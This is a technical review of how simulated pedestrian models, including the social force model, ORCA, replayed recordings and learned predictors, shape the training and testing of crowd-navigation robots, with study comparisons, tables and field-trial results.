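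They also added an optional force for people walking together, such as a group of museum visitors. It pushes members back when they leave a four-by-two-metre box around the group's centre. Without it, ten simulated visitors spread out into a line as they moved between exhibits.

Later users have changed the model again. When Van Der Meer and colleagues simulated five people crossing a circle, the original version brought them close to collision in the middle because each person kept turning towards the goal. The researchers then made each person turn towards the total force, including the repulsion, and the five kept apart. The comparison shows that the change makes simulated people better at avoiding one another, but not that it makes them more realistic, since real people may not avoid one another as well.

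### ORCA and the shared duty to avoid

ORCA, short for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, has no forces that grow with closeness. Each person first works out which velocities would lead to a collision within a set time, and then picks the best of the rest. In the notation of Van Der Meer and colleagues, slightly simplified,

V = D \ ∪ⱼ Fⱼ,  v′ = argmin ‖v − v⁰‖ over all v in V.

D contains every velocity the person can physically reach, and Fⱼ contains the velocities that neighbour j's movement rules out. Removing every Fⱼ from D leaves V, and the person chooses the velocity in V nearest to v⁰, which is full speed towards the goal.

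Suppose a robot and a person, both represented as discs with a radius of 0.3 metres, approach each other head-on, each moving at 1 metre per second. Their centres are four metres apart, so they will be level in two seconds. To pass without touching, the centres must then be at least 0.6 metres apart, which requires a combined sideways speed of about 0.3 metres per second. If they split this equally, each plans to move sideways at 0.15 metres per second, shifting 0.3 metres in the two seconds.

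If the person is looking at a phone and walks straight on, the robot's shift is 0.3 metres short and the discs collide. A robot that recalculates along the way detects the shortfall, but it plans to make up only half of it, or 0.15 metres, and leaves the rest to the person again. At the next recalculation it leaves 0.075 metres. Each recalculation brings the robot closer to a safe path but still leaves part of the correction to the person, so whether the robot clears the person depends on how often it recalculates and how much time is left. ORCA guarantees that nobody collides only if everyone follows ORCA (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *SocNavBench*).

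Because ORCA pedestrians choose the nearest allowed velocity, they change course only enough to avoid contact, and two of them pass with almost no space between them unless the engineer enlarges the discs. The rule does not model personal space, hesitation or curiosity about the robot. Chen and colleagues drew the parameters of their ORCA pedestrians at random to make the crowd less uniform, but every pedestrian still did part of the avoiding whenever the robot was visible.

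Other simulators add details that ORCA and the force models leave out. Liang, Patel and colleagues, in *Crowd-Steer*, made walking speed depend on the free space ahead, since people slow down in dense crowds. A pedestrian in their simulator walks at

V = min( preferred speed, [ S α / (H (1 + β)) ]² ),

where S is the free space ahead, H is the person's height divided by 1.72 metres, and α and β are constants that account for stride and the need for personal space. Once the crowd is dense enough for the second expression to apply, halving the free space cuts the speed to a quarter.

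Liang and colleagues also used the formula in the robot's reward. The robot loses points when it takes up space that a pedestrian needs to keep walking at the same speed. This gives it a reason to be considerate, which the rewards described earlier did not. A mistake in the formula would therefore affect both how the simulated pedestrians move and how the robot's behaviour around them is scored. The training also assumes that pedestrians cooperate in avoiding the robot.

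### Recordings and learned predictors

Engineers can replay the recorded movements of real people instead of writing rules for simulated ones. Biswas and colleagues built SocNavBench, a simulator for testing robots, from two widely used sets of pedestrian recordings. Its 33 scenes last up to a minute each and contain 24 to 72 people, who follow, pass and wait for one another as they did in the recordings. Each person's position depends only on the time in the recording, so if the robot drives into someone, the simulator counts a collision and the person keeps walking as recorded.

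No robot was present when the pedestrians were recorded. Biswas and colleagues treat the recorded paths as the ones people preferred, and argue that a considerate robot should not make anyone depart from them. They think this holds on a wide pavement or in a large atrium, where people walk in streams and it is rude for one robot to cut across. The assumption fails in a supermarket aisle, where a lone shopper walks down the middle but moves over when someone comes the other way. A replayed shopper stays in the middle, so the robot would score worse in a test for expecting the courtesy people normally show each other. The assumption is reasonable in a hospital corridor if the robot carries laundry and should give way to nurses and wheelchair users anyway.

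Biswas and colleagues replayed recorded pedestrians rather than simulating reactive ones, because every available rule for reacting would include assumptions about speed and acceptable distance, and the tests would then reward robots for matching those assumptions. But replayed pedestrians don't react to the robot, which is a problem for robots that rely on cooperation. To test an ORCA robot, they had to make it responsible for all of the avoiding. It still hit pedestrians in 8 of the 33 scenes, often because it began to turn too late.

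A learned trajectory predictor, which falls between a recording and a hand-written rule, is usually a neural network that takes the recent paths of everyone in a scene and predicts where each person will go next. Social LSTM, an early example that Chen and colleagues describe, uses a small network with a memory for each person and shares information between neighbouring networks, so each person's prediction depends on the others. To simulate a crowd, the engineer moves everyone to the predicted positions, adds these positions to the paths, and runs the predictor again. The crowd can respond to a robot if the engineer enters the robot as one more person.

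These responses are guesses when the training data contain no robots. Entering the robot as a person also assumes that people respond to robots as they do to other people. Each prediction feeds into the next, so small errors build up, as Wang and colleagues suspected of their learned crowd. Predictors that can generate several possible futures are also prone to mode collapse, mentioned by Chen and colleagues, in which the network produces only a few of the paths people might take. For example, it may always predict that a guest who could pass on either side will pass on the left, which gives the robot no reason to prepare for the guest passing on the right.

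### Hiding the robot

Engineers can hide the robot from the simulated people with any of the reactive rules. In the social force model, they leave the robot out of the sum of repulsions, and in ORCA, they remove the limits it would place on people's velocities. The people then avoid each other but not the robot. Van Der Meer and colleagues hid the robot only during training.

When simulated people can see the robot, their next movements depend on its state as well as on their own positions and velocities. If the robot is hidden from them, nothing it does can change where they go, so it can't learn to rely on people yielding.

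Hiding the robot from simulated people also prevents it from learning from their reactions. Signalling brings it no reward, as with replayed people, and it can't learn that it has startled someone, because nobody flinches. People may walk into it from behind, which real pedestrians rarely do, and the robot is penalised for the collision. This gives it good reason to avoid anywhere people might walk, which is safe but may leave it waiting at the edge of a busy lobby.

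This kind of simulation can supply as many new crowds as the engineer needs, at any density, unlike recordings. Chen and colleagues used the hidden setting mainly to test prediction. They also removed the penalty for getting uncomfortably close, so that the results would depend only on how well the robot anticipated people's movements.

### How people treat robots

When engineers make the robot visible to simulated pedestrians, the usual simulators treat it as another pedestrian. Shiomi and colleagues checked this assumption against what people did in a shopping mall, where a 1.2-metre humanoid robot roamed a corridor and told people about the shops. They recorded the paths of 266 pedestrians in an hour, and two people independently sorted the paths into four patterns.

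| What the pedestrian did | Number | How the simulator reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approached the robot and stopped to talk | 70 | Walks to the robot and stops about 0.9 m away |
| Stopped to watch from further away | 69 | Walks towards the robot and stops about 2.4 m away |
| Slowed down while passing | 11 | Walks at 62% of normal speed within 4 m |
| Only avoided a collision | 116 | Follows the avoidance rule alone |

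Only 44 per cent of the pedestrians behaved like ordinary simulated pedestrians. More than half changed their walk because the robot interested them, and most of these came towards it. A robot trained in a standard simulator would never have encountered anyone who did this. The proportions would probably differ for other robots, since this one was there to attract attention and a plain delivery robot that people see every day would attract less. Shiomi and colleagues also describe an adult who repeatedly stood in front of a robot to block it, and their simulator has no separate rule for that behaviour.

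One experiment tested whether people avoid a robot more strongly than they avoid each other. Fourteen volunteers each walked towards an oncoming robot nine times, and a search program adjusted the avoidance rule until simulated paths matched the real ones. In this rule, the avoidance force at distance d is A e^(−d/B), where A is its strength and B is its range. The best values for the robot were A = 0.62 and B = 1.07, compared with A = 1.13 and B = 0.71 between people.

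Shiomi and colleagues expected stronger avoidance of the robot but didn't clearly find it. At equal distances, the two sets of values give weaker avoidance of the robot within about 1.3 metres and stronger avoidance beyond that, as if people moved aside earlier and more gently. With 14 volunteers, this is only suggestive. The volunteers also knew that the robot would not change course, so they had to do all the avoiding themselves, which people in a mall might not do.

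The team used the simulator with all four patterns to predict how the robot would perform in a mall corridor, steering it with the same kind of avoidance rule. The simulated robot caused no collisions at densities up to 0.03 people per square metre. In the real corridor it made 27 trips at similar densities, and none of the 160 people who came within five metres had to swerve suddenly. But the robot was slower than predicted. At the lowest density it moved at 59 per cent of its empty-corridor pace, compared with the predicted 79 per cent. Shiomi and colleagues suspect that the simulated people behaved too regularly, because the rules reproduce only average behaviour.

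## What navigation policies learn from different pedestrian models

ORCA and the social force model produce different crowds, so a robot trained with one should learn different habits from a robot trained with the other. Testing this requires keeping the learning algorithm the same while changing the crowd, as Van Der Meer and colleagues did in 2025 with three pedestrian models. In *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023) trained robots among a mixture of two pedestrian models. Both teams used the same three learning algorithms (CADRL, LSTM-RL and SARL), and neither tested a robot with real people.

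### Three ways to take in a crowd

All three algorithms train a neural network to estimate V(s), the discounted reward that the robot can still expect from situation s. CADRL and SARL then look one step ahead. For each velocity u that the robot could choose, they work out the next situation s′ and pick

u* = argmax_u [ R(s, u) + γ̄ V(s′) ],

where R is the immediate reward and γ̄ is the discount for one step. To work out s′, CADRL assumes that other people keep their current velocity for a moment. Anything the robot expects them to do after that is contained in V, and V comes from the simulated crowd. If that crowd always made way, V will be high even when the robot is heading straight for somebody.

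The algorithms differ in how they handle several people at once. *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced CADRL, which was designed for two parties. Its network learned first from 500 paths generated by ORCA and then from encounters with a copy of itself. In a crowd, CADRL scores each velocity separately for each person and chooses the velocity with the highest minimum score, so it never scores a velocity for two people together.

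*Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) introduced LSTM-RL to handle any number of people. It feeds data about each person in turn into a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which keeps a running summary of fixed length. People are entered in order from the furthest to the nearest, so that the nearest has the most influence.

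Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind CADRL, objected that the nearest person isn't always the most important. Their algorithm, SARL, learns to give each person an attention score αᵢ and describes the crowd as a weighted sum,

c = Σᵢ softmax(αᵢ) hᵢ,

where hᵢ describes the interaction between the robot and person i, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. In one crowded scene, the highest score went to the person most likely to come close in the next few steps, although somebody else was nearer. A person close by who was walking away got a low score.

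The same team compared the algorithms in 500 test crossings among ORCA pedestrians, once with the robot hidden from the pedestrians and once with it visible:

| Robot | Success when hidden | Success when visible |
|---|---|---|
| Steered by ORCA | 43% | 99% |
| CADRL | 78% | 94% |
| LSTM-RL | 95% | 98% |
| SARL | 100% | 99% |

The ORCA robot's extra margin of 0.1 metres in the visible test will have helped it a little, but its success depended mostly on help from the pedestrians. SARL did equally well without that help.

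### A robot that only knows how to stop

A very crude robot can also do well if the simulated people are helpful enough. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) tested two such robots in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*. Both drive straight towards their goal, but one stops whenever a person comes within 0.2 metres, while the other has no sensors. The team sent both through crowds of 5 to 49 simulated people crossing a circle, with 100 random arrangements for each crowd size.

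In ORCA crowds, both crude robots reached the goal much sooner than a robot steered by ORCA. The pedestrians went around them, so they could keep to the shortest path, whereas the ORCA robot did its share of the avoiding. The robot that stops when someone is close did about as well as the best of the trained robots.

Social-force crowds were much harder for both robots. The blind robot collided in more than 70 per cent of cases, and the stopping robot no longer reached its goal at densities above 0.2 people per square metre. Deadlock may partly explain the stopping robot's failures. With the parameters that Helbing and colleagues published in 2000, a pedestrian who walks straight at a stopped robot comes to rest about 0.2 metres away, which is roughly the distance at which this robot stays still. Mavrogiannis and colleagues concluded that testing an algorithm only in an ORCA crowd does not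 necessarily show how well it performs.

### Twenty-seven policies in three kinds of crowd

Van Der Meer and colleagues trained each of the three algorithms among pedestrians simulated with ORCA, SFM and HSFM, and varied the scene. In the circular crossing, everyone starts on the edge of a circle with a 7-metre radius and heads for the opposite side, so the crowd meets in the middle. In parallel traffic, the robot drives against a stream of people through a space 14 metres long and 3 metres wide. A hybrid setting picked one of the two scenes at random for each training episode.

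This gave 27 policies, each tested with all three pedestrian models in both scenes. The crowds ranged from 5 to 25 people, and the tests totalled 3,000 episodes. The simulated people could not see the robot during training but could see it in the tests.

None of the trained robots hit anyone in 81,000 episodes, though some failed to arrive within the 50-second limit. SARL succeeded in nearly every episode at every crowd size. CADRL and LSTM-RL did less well as the crowd grew, and the ORCA robot and the two crude ones did much worse. The blind robot drives to its goal at constant speed and cannot run out of time, so its failures must have been collisions. This shows that collisions were possible in these tests and that the trained robots learned to avoid them.

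To compare the pedestrian models, the team focused on the three SARL policies trained in the hybrid setting. The robot trained among SFM pedestrians was the most cautious. It stayed more than half a metre from people for the largest share of the time, had the lowest acceleration and jerk, and changed its behaviour least as the crowd grew. The robot trained among HSFM pedestrians took the shortest paths and arrived soonest. The robot trained among ORCA pedestrians did worst on personal space, acceleration and jerk, especially in large crowds.

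In one pair of episodes, the SFM-trained and HSFM-trained robots started from the same place in the same crowd. The SFM-trained robot slowed down in the middle, where people's paths crossed, while the HSFM-trained robot went closer to people and covered more ground in the same time.

The training scene also affected how the robots behaved. SARL robots trained in parallel traffic, where people are packed more tightly, kept further away from people and moved more smoothly, but sometimes ran out of time because they avoided the crowd. Those trained in the circular crossing always arrived but passed closer to people. Robots trained in both scenes were the fastest and smoothest. They also coped best with three scenes that none of the policies had trained in: a stream of people to cross, a group standing still and a crowd wandering at random.

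### Where the extra caution comes from

The reward did not require most of this caution. The robot gained 1 point for arriving, lost 0.25 for a collision, and lost a little whenever the gap to the nearest person was below 0.2 metres. The discount made an arrival t seconds away worth about 0.9ᵗ points. A robot seven seconds from its goal could therefore gain about 0.48 points, and a one-second delay would reduce that by about 0.05. It would lose the same amount by spending one second at a gap of 0.1 metres.

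The reward penalised the robot only for coming within 0.2 metres of a person, but the team measured personal space at 0.5 metres. Any distance the robot kept between 0.2 and 0.5 metres was a precaution against what people might do next, so it depended on how the simulated people moved.

The simulated pedestrians couldn't see the robot, so the three robots could learn only from how pedestrians moved among one another. The main difference was probably how easy those movements were to predict. The ORCA-trained robot behaved worst, but this cannot be because it had learned to count on pedestrians to do their half of the avoiding.

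Van Der Meer and colleagues similarly suggest that the smoother motion of HSFM pedestrians led the robot to pass closer to them. Pedestrians in the plain social force model move more jerkily, as Farina and colleagues found at their simulated doorway, so a robot has to leave more room to avoid them. Real walkers don't vibrate like this, so if the explanation is right, the most considerate robot keeps its distance partly because of a fault in its pedestrian model.

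Some of the difference in the robots' behaviour could also come from the demonstrations they learned from first. Before reinforcement learning, each policy learned to imitate 3,000 episodes in which the robot followed the same rule as the crowd. The ORCA-trained robot therefore started by copying an ORCA robot, which passes people with almost no space to spare, and the SFM-trained robot started by copying one that a simulated force pushes away from people. Testing this explanation would have required using the same demonstrations for all three crowds.

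The comparison also uses only one trained network for each pedestrian model. Thousands of test episodes show precisely how those three networks behave, but not how much the behaviour would change if the team retrained a network from a different random start. The differences between SFM and HSFM training are plausible and have a sensible explanation, but they would be much more convincing if they recurred across a few training runs.

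### Whether the test crowd matters

The pedestrian model used in training affected these three robots much more than the one used in the test. Van Der Meer and colleagues conclude that the choice of model is more critical for training than for testing. This is true of SARL in their experiment, but the test crowd did affect the simpler robots, which succeeded most often among ORCA pedestrians, less often among HSFM and least often among SFM.

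Everyone in the test crowds could see the robot and tried to avoid it. When Chen and colleagues made the crowd ignore the robot instead, their ORCA robot's success rate fell from 99 to 43 per cent. Testing the three SARL policies in a crowd that ignored the robot might have shown far larger differences between them than changing the crowd's avoidance rule.

The team's evidence on transfer between crowds has a related problem. They divided each robot's results in an unfamiliar crowd by its results in the kind it had trained with. The SFM-trained and HSFM-trained robots kept more distance and accelerated less when they moved to an ORCA crowd, while the ORCA-trained robot accelerated more when it moved to either of the others. The team takes this as a sign that force-based training generalizes better. But ORCA crowds are easier to get through, so any robot should do better when it moves into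 one and worse when it moves out. The direct comparison, in which all three robots faced the same mixture of crowds, is better evidence.

### Mixed pedestrians and a curriculum

Sigal and colleagues were interested in whether training in small, uniform crowds prepares a robot for harder ones. Their baseline followed the original SARL set-up, with five ORCA pedestrians crossing a circle with a radius of 4 metres. They compared it with three other ways of training:

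- With mixed pedestrians, some people followed ORCA and some followed the social force model.
- With a curriculum, the robot spent 5,000 episodes in the circle and then 5,000 in a square with ten people, some of whom stood still.
- With both, the robot began among ORCA pedestrians in the circle and then moved to the square, where the pedestrians were mixed.

The tests took place in four harder scenes with 10 to 20 mixed pedestrians. Two scenes were about twice as large as those in training, and the other two were twice as dense. In the original small test, a robot steered by ORCA had succeeded almost every time. In the harder scenes it succeeded in 36 per cent of episodes and collided in the other 64. SARL did better under every kind of training:

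| SARL training | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Time to goal | Time spent within 0.2 m of someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83% | 17% | 0% | 11.2 s | 21% |
| Mixed pedestrians | 84% | 15% | 1% | 12.2 s | 18% |
| Curriculum | 80% | 7% | 13% | 14.6 s | 12% |
| Both | 95% | 4% | 1% | 12.6 s | 13% |

Each row covers 200 test episodes. Luck in the choice of episodes could explain the one-point gain from mixed pedestrians alone, but not the 12-point gap between the baseline and the combined training.

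The curriculum cut collisions from 17 per cent to 7, but the success rate fell slightly because timeouts rose from none to 13 per cent. The success rate counts both as failures, although a person in the robot's way would much prefer a late robot to a collision. Mixed pedestrians alone hardly reduced collisions, but combining them with the curriculum eliminated nearly all the timeouts, so the two changes seem to have worked together.

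Sigal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a crowded square. The baseline robot gave a high value to driving at full speed into the densest part of the crowd, and it hit somebody three seconds later. The robot with the combined training gave high values to a wider range of moves and went towards an area that was about to clear.

The other algorithms did not benefit in the same way. CADRL stayed between 73 and 77 per cent whatever the training. LSTM-RL rose from 56 per cent to 61 with mixed pedestrians, but fell to 25 with the curriculum and reached only 49 with both. Sigal and colleagues infer that only SARL has the capacity to use more varied experience. They may be right, but LSTM-RL's large swings could also mean that the result of a single training run depends partly on chance.

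The tests can't show why the ORCA robot failed, because the harder ones differed from the original in the pedestrians' rule, the number of people, the size and shape of the space and, in half the scenes, the density. Sigal and colleagues blame the pedestrians' rule, because ORCA relies on everyone else using it too. The 2018 result with a hidden robot shows that performance can fall this much when pedestrians don't cooperate, even if the crowd's size and density stay the same. The 2025 comparison varied crowd size and pedestrian model separately, and the ORCA robot did worse both when the crowd grew and when the pedestrians followed a force-based rule. Crowd size and the pedestrians' rule probably both contributed to the fall in 2023.

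The tests also favoured the combined training. Half took place in squares, and all included social-force pedestrians. The baseline robot had trained with neither, while the robot with the combined training had practised with smaller or less dense versions of both. Its 95 per cent result is good evidence that it could cope with bigger and denser versions of familiar scenes. To show that it could cope with unfamiliar people, the team would have needed to test it with a pedestrian model that no robot had trained with.

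### How the two studies fit together

The studies measured different things, which is why they seem to disagree about how much the pedestrian model matters. Van Der Meer and colleagues found that it shaped the robot's social behaviour, while Sigal and colleagues found that adding a second model barely improved the robot's success. The SARL robots in the 2025 comparison hardly ever failed, so the effect could only appear in their social behaviour. In the 2023 study, mixed pedestrians also made SARL slightly slower and reduced the time it spent very close to people. These changes are small, but they are in the direction we would expect from the later study for a robot trained with some social-force pedestrians.

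It is harder to explain why SARL robots trained only among ORCA pedestrians collided in 17 per cent of episodes in one study and never in the other. Density doesn't account for the difference, because the parallel traffic in the 2025 tests, with 25 people, had about 0.6 people per square metre, three times the density of the most crowded scene in 2023.

Hiding the robot from simulated pedestrians during training is a better candidate explanation. Sigal and colleagues describe their training as interactive, meaning that simulated people can react to the robot. A robot that trains among ORCA pedestrians who make way for it can learn to drive at them, and will then run into people who make way later or less. Van Der Meer and colleagues' robots got no help avoiding collisions in training, but in the tests everyone around them also tried to avoid collisions. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' street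 robot did best after training with recorded walkers who ignored it.

The simulated pedestrians also differed in other ways. Van Der Meer and colleagues gave everyone the same body size and top speed, whereas Sigal and colleagues varied both in their 2025 crowds, making some people 50% faster than others. Their pedestrians could also correct course every hundredth of a second. Neither team trained the same robot both hidden and visible, so the explanation remains a guess, though it would be fairly easy to test.

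In the 2021 experiment, Mavrogiannis and colleagues also trained robots in both kinds of crowd, but got the reverse of what Van Der Meer and colleagues found. Robots trained among social-force pedestrians were faster and had more collisions, while those trained among ORCA pedestrians were more conservative. The two teams used different pedestrians, even though both called their rule the social force model. The 2025 version includes a sideways force that helps people get around each other, and small changes of this kind can greatly change how a crowd moves. An engineer therefore can't assume that social-force training will make a robot cautious without checking which version is used and whether its simulated people can see the robot.

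The studies agree more closely that training in varied scenes helps. Van Der Meer and colleagues got their best results by choosing between two scenes at random in each episode. Sigal and colleagues found that random scenes generally worked less well than a fixed order, but their best robot had also trained in more than one scene. Any mixture seems to be better than a single scene, and the best order may depend on the scenes.

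Van Der Meer and colleagues recommend training in several scenes with HSFM pedestrians, then testing with ORCA and SFM pedestrians in scenes the robot has not seen. This is a sensible way to detect a fragile navigation policy before deployment. It cannot show which robot people would prefer to share a lobby with, because half a metre of space and low jerk are only indirect measures of comfort. Some guests might mind a robot that hesitates in front of them more than one that passes smoothly at 40 centimetres. As a next step, Van Der Meer and colleagues suggest tuning the models to recordings of real crowds. This would improve how simulated people walk, but it would not improve how they respond to a robot unless the recordings included one.

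## What happens when real pedestrians depart from the model

A robot that plans a path through a crowd has to assume something about how much room people will make for it. If it assumes that nobody will move, it may find no safe path and stop, but if it assumes that everybody will, it may drive at someone who doesn't. The robot and the person may also keep choosing the same side, even when both are willing to move.

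### Freezing

An ORCA robot freezes when its neighbours' movements rule out every velocity it could choose. *Frozone* (2020) describes the same problem in other robots, which halt or rock back and forth indefinitely because every possible velocity might lead to a collision.

One cause is that predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, which *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls an uncertainty explosion. Suppose two people walk towards a robot side by side, three metres apart, and the robot allows for each of them drifting sideways with an acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s². After two seconds, each could be 0.4 metres off course, leaving at least 2.2 metres between them. After four seconds, each could be 1.6 metres off course, which could close the gap. Real walkers would be very unlikely to close it, especially with a robot coming through.

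According to the same paper, a robot could know each person's path perfectly and still freeze if its planning left out cooperation. In a dense crowd, there may be no opening until somebody moves over for the robot. The mistake is to treat people's paths as fixed. They are fixed in training when the robot learns among replayed recordings of people or simulated people who can't see it.

*Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting ORCA inside the robot's planner. The planner predicts that the two people the robot would hit soonest will do their share to avoid a collision, and it treats everyone else as a stationary obstacle. The robot can then head for a gap that someone has not opened yet. This makes freezing less likely, but the robot now depends on that person to open it.

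Stopping can also cause trouble where there is plenty of space. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analysed six hours of video of two types of cleaning robot at a large European airport. In one clip, a robot stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child. The passengers stopped too, waited a few seconds and walked around it on both sides. As they did, the robot set off again into the path of the mother and child, who had to hurry past.

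The robot gave the passengers no sign of whether it was letting them go first or was stuck. A robot trained among simulated people who ignore it can't learn that its stops cause this confusion. But the researchers watched the robots from the outside, so their study can't show whether the robots' designers used simulated people.

### Stepping the same way

Two people who meet head-on sometimes step to the same side, correct themselves at the same moment and block each other again. Siebinga (2024), in *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa*, argues that the usual pedestrian models fail to reproduce this because their simulated walkers respond only to others' current positions and movements, without anticipating which side the other person will choose.

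Each of Siebinga's simulated walkers plans a path and estimates how likely the other walker is to go straight on, pass on the left or pass on the right. When the risk of coming too close exceeds a personal limit, the walker makes a new plan. Each walker takes about half a second to notice a change in the other's movement, so both can commit to the same side before either realises.

Siebinga ran 100 encounters in each of several settings and counted those in which both walkers changed sides at least twice. This happened 6 times when identical walkers met exactly head-on, and never when each started 10 centimetres off centre. It happened 3 times when both expected, by custom, to pass on the same side. When their expectations conflicted, it happened 26 times, and 25 encounters ended in a collision. Siebinga thinks real people would avoid most of these collisions by gesturing or speaking, which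 many robots can't do.

A robot could learn a conflicting expectation from a human model that always passes on one side. Recordings may not correct that expectation, since none of the trajectory studies Siebinga cites report this dance, and one researcher failed to reproduce it in a laboratory. This lack of data also means that nobody has properly checked Siebinga's model against real encounters.

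Robots can handle these encounters without predicting them. The robot in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) quickly commits to one side even when it has no reason to prefer either. In laboratory tests it reliably passed people, including those who chose the side that conflicted with its own preference. *SHINE* (2024) gives encouraging evidence from a single real encounter, in which a person began to pass on one side and then switched to the other, and the robot smoothly changed sides in response.

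### Expecting people to yield

In the 2022 laboratory tests, the robot passed consistently closer to people who were unaware of it, because they did nothing to avoid it. It could still avoid them by itself, but a robot that has learned to rely on people moving out of its way may not be able to.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, made the comparison missing from the earlier navigation studies. They trained the same kind of robot both visible to simulated pedestrians and hidden from them. The robots trained while visible collided in 0.9 per cent of tests when pedestrians avoided them and in 49.5 per cent when pedestrians didn't. For the robots trained while hidden, the figures were 0.1 and 2.9 per cent. These results strongly support the idea that robots learn to depend on simulated people making way,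 although the tests were simulated too. Yao and colleagues point out that real pedestrians looking at their phones may not notice a robot.

At the airport, people usually made way for the robots. One robot drove towards the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and turned its wheel from side to side. It eventually went around the queue, where a third person had to step aside. Another robot kept cleaning outside a busy toilet and drove between waiting passengers and their luggage.

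In a simulator that represents people as separate discs, the space inside a queue, or between a traveller and a suitcase, is like any other gap. Brown and colleagues report that the robots mostly avoided collisions and caused only brief delays. The robots would therefore score well on a test that counted collisions, partly because passengers kept getting out of their way.

### Recognising unpredictable people

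No human model will cover everyone, so a robot also needs a way to recognise people unlike those in its training. *Stranger Danger!* (Pohland, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adds this ability in three steps to SARL, the navigation algorithm that uses attention scores.

They began by making the simulated pedestrians less regular. Each pedestrian has a deviation value ρ and moves with velocity

v = (1 − ρ) v_ORCA + ρ v_random.

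A pedestrian with ρ = 0 follows ORCA exactly, and one with ρ = 0.5 weights ORCA and random movement equally. Training started with ordinary ORCA pedestrians, and the maximum ρ rose by 0.1 every 2,000 episodes until it reached 0.5.

Next, they trained a separate network to estimate each person's ρ from up to five seconds of speed and acceleration data. They trained the robot's value network with the true ρ so that it could learn to use ρ before relying on estimates.

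Finally, they changed the reward to encourage the robot to keep further from unpredictable people. At each step where its gap to a person is smaller than 0.2 + ρ metres, the robot loses 0.125 points per metre of shortfall. At a gap of 0.3 metres, it loses nothing near a fully predictable person, but 0.05 points per step near someone with ρ = 0.5.

The main test used 100 random scenes with up to 20 pedestrians, who followed ORCA or CADRL or walked in straight lines. The table shows the effect of adding each change to the previous ones. The last column gives the average for the hardest tenth of the episodes.

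| Robot | Episodes with a collision | Total collisions | Time in people's personal space | Same, hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 26% | 153 | 17.0% | 47.6% |
| With irregular pedestrians in training | 13% | 39 | 13.5% | 38.5% |
| With estimates of ρ as well | 20% | 84 | 13.1% | 38.2% |
| With the new reward as well | 11% | 28 | 10.8% | 31.3% |

The full method cut total collisions by 82 per cent, with almost no change in average travel time. The number of episodes with a collision fell by only 58 per cent, because the original robot's collisions were concentrated in a few episodes, with about six in each.

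Training with irregular pedestrians alone produced most of the improvement. Adding the estimates without the new reward made collisions more common, perhaps because the robot learned quirks of the artificial noise. The complete robot collided in only two fewer episodes than the one trained only with irregular pedestrians, a difference that could easily be luck.

The other results give a stronger reason to estimate ρ. The complete robot intruded less on personal space and was faster in the hardest episodes. In another 500 trials with increasingly erratic ORCA pedestrians, it was the only version whose success rate didn't drop sharply. Robots required to keep a larger fixed distance from everyone did not do as well, because they often ran out of time.

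The method has two weaknesses that could matter in a real crowd. The estimate uses only a person's own speed and acceleration, so it can't account for whether that person had a reason to swerve. The robot also needs room to keep its distance. In a narrow corridor full of people who don't move like ORCA pedestrians, a robot trying to keep a gap of up to 0.7 metres from each of them could well freeze.

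Pohland and colleagues also tested the policy on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with one forward-facing camera. They compared it with the original SARL in three familiar situations, where people crossed the robot's path, passed it or were overtaken by it. They also compared the two policies when a person stood still or stopped walking, which was unfamiliar because ORCA pedestrians in training never stand still. The policies behaved similarly in the familiar situations, but the new one kept further from the person than SARL did in the unfamiliar ones.

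So the robot could recognise some real behaviour as unusual and respond to it. But standing still is only mildly unusual, and the team did not test erratic walking because the camera had a narrow view and image processing was slow. They describe the difference in words and give no distances or collision rates, so the trial doesn't show that the 82 per cent reduction would carry over to real people.

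Yao and colleagues use errors in the robot's predictions about a person as a more direct sign that the person is unfamiliar. The robot compares each person's position with its earlier predictions and keeps a margin of error around the next ones. The margin grows whenever an error exceeds it and shrinks otherwise. Each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so the margin settles where it covers about 90 per cent of errors. Training penalises the robot for entering these margins.

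In one real-world test, a person walked in a circle around the robot. The robot's predictor did not predict this, and the margins for its more distant predictions grew large. Once the person stood still, the margins shrank to almost nothing in about three seconds. The robot also travelled through sparse and dense groups on an outdoor terrace, but the results only describe individual runs. Yao and colleagues plan larger real-world experiments, which they call the hardest test of unfamiliar behaviour.

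### How much testing has involved real people

To test the crowd simulator they published in 2020, Liang and colleagues ran two robots in real corridors and at junctions with one to three people per square metre, and report that the robots avoided every collision. They do not give the number of runs or participants, so readers cannot judge how strong this evidence is. In simulation, the same policy succeeded in only 67 per cent of attempts in a corridor with 18 pedestrians. The real encounters may have been easier, or the real people may have been more helpful.

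Liang and colleagues report that simulation and reality matched more than 80 per cent of the time. This figure compares the velocities of a simulated and a real robot moving around stationary obstacles, so it is evidence of how well the simulation reproduces motors and friction, not how well it reproduces people. The researchers also warn that the robot may find no path when there are more than four people per square metre.

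Recent trials are often small too. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed the robot's path in ten trials, and it avoided them every time. A robot that hit someone in one encounter out of ten, on average, would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing ten trials without a collision. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) presents a single successful run among visitors at an exhibition venue and acknowledges that broader field studies are needed.

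Samavi and colleagues report that, on its first outings in Munich, their robot drove itself for 6.73 kilometres in just under two hours. An operator had to take over 49 times, or about once every 137 metres.

| Area | Distance | Takeovers | Takeovers per km | Average number of people detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central campus | 3.75 km | 20 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Pavements beside roads | 2.02 km | 27 | 13.4 | 2.7 |
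| Indoors | 0.96 km | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

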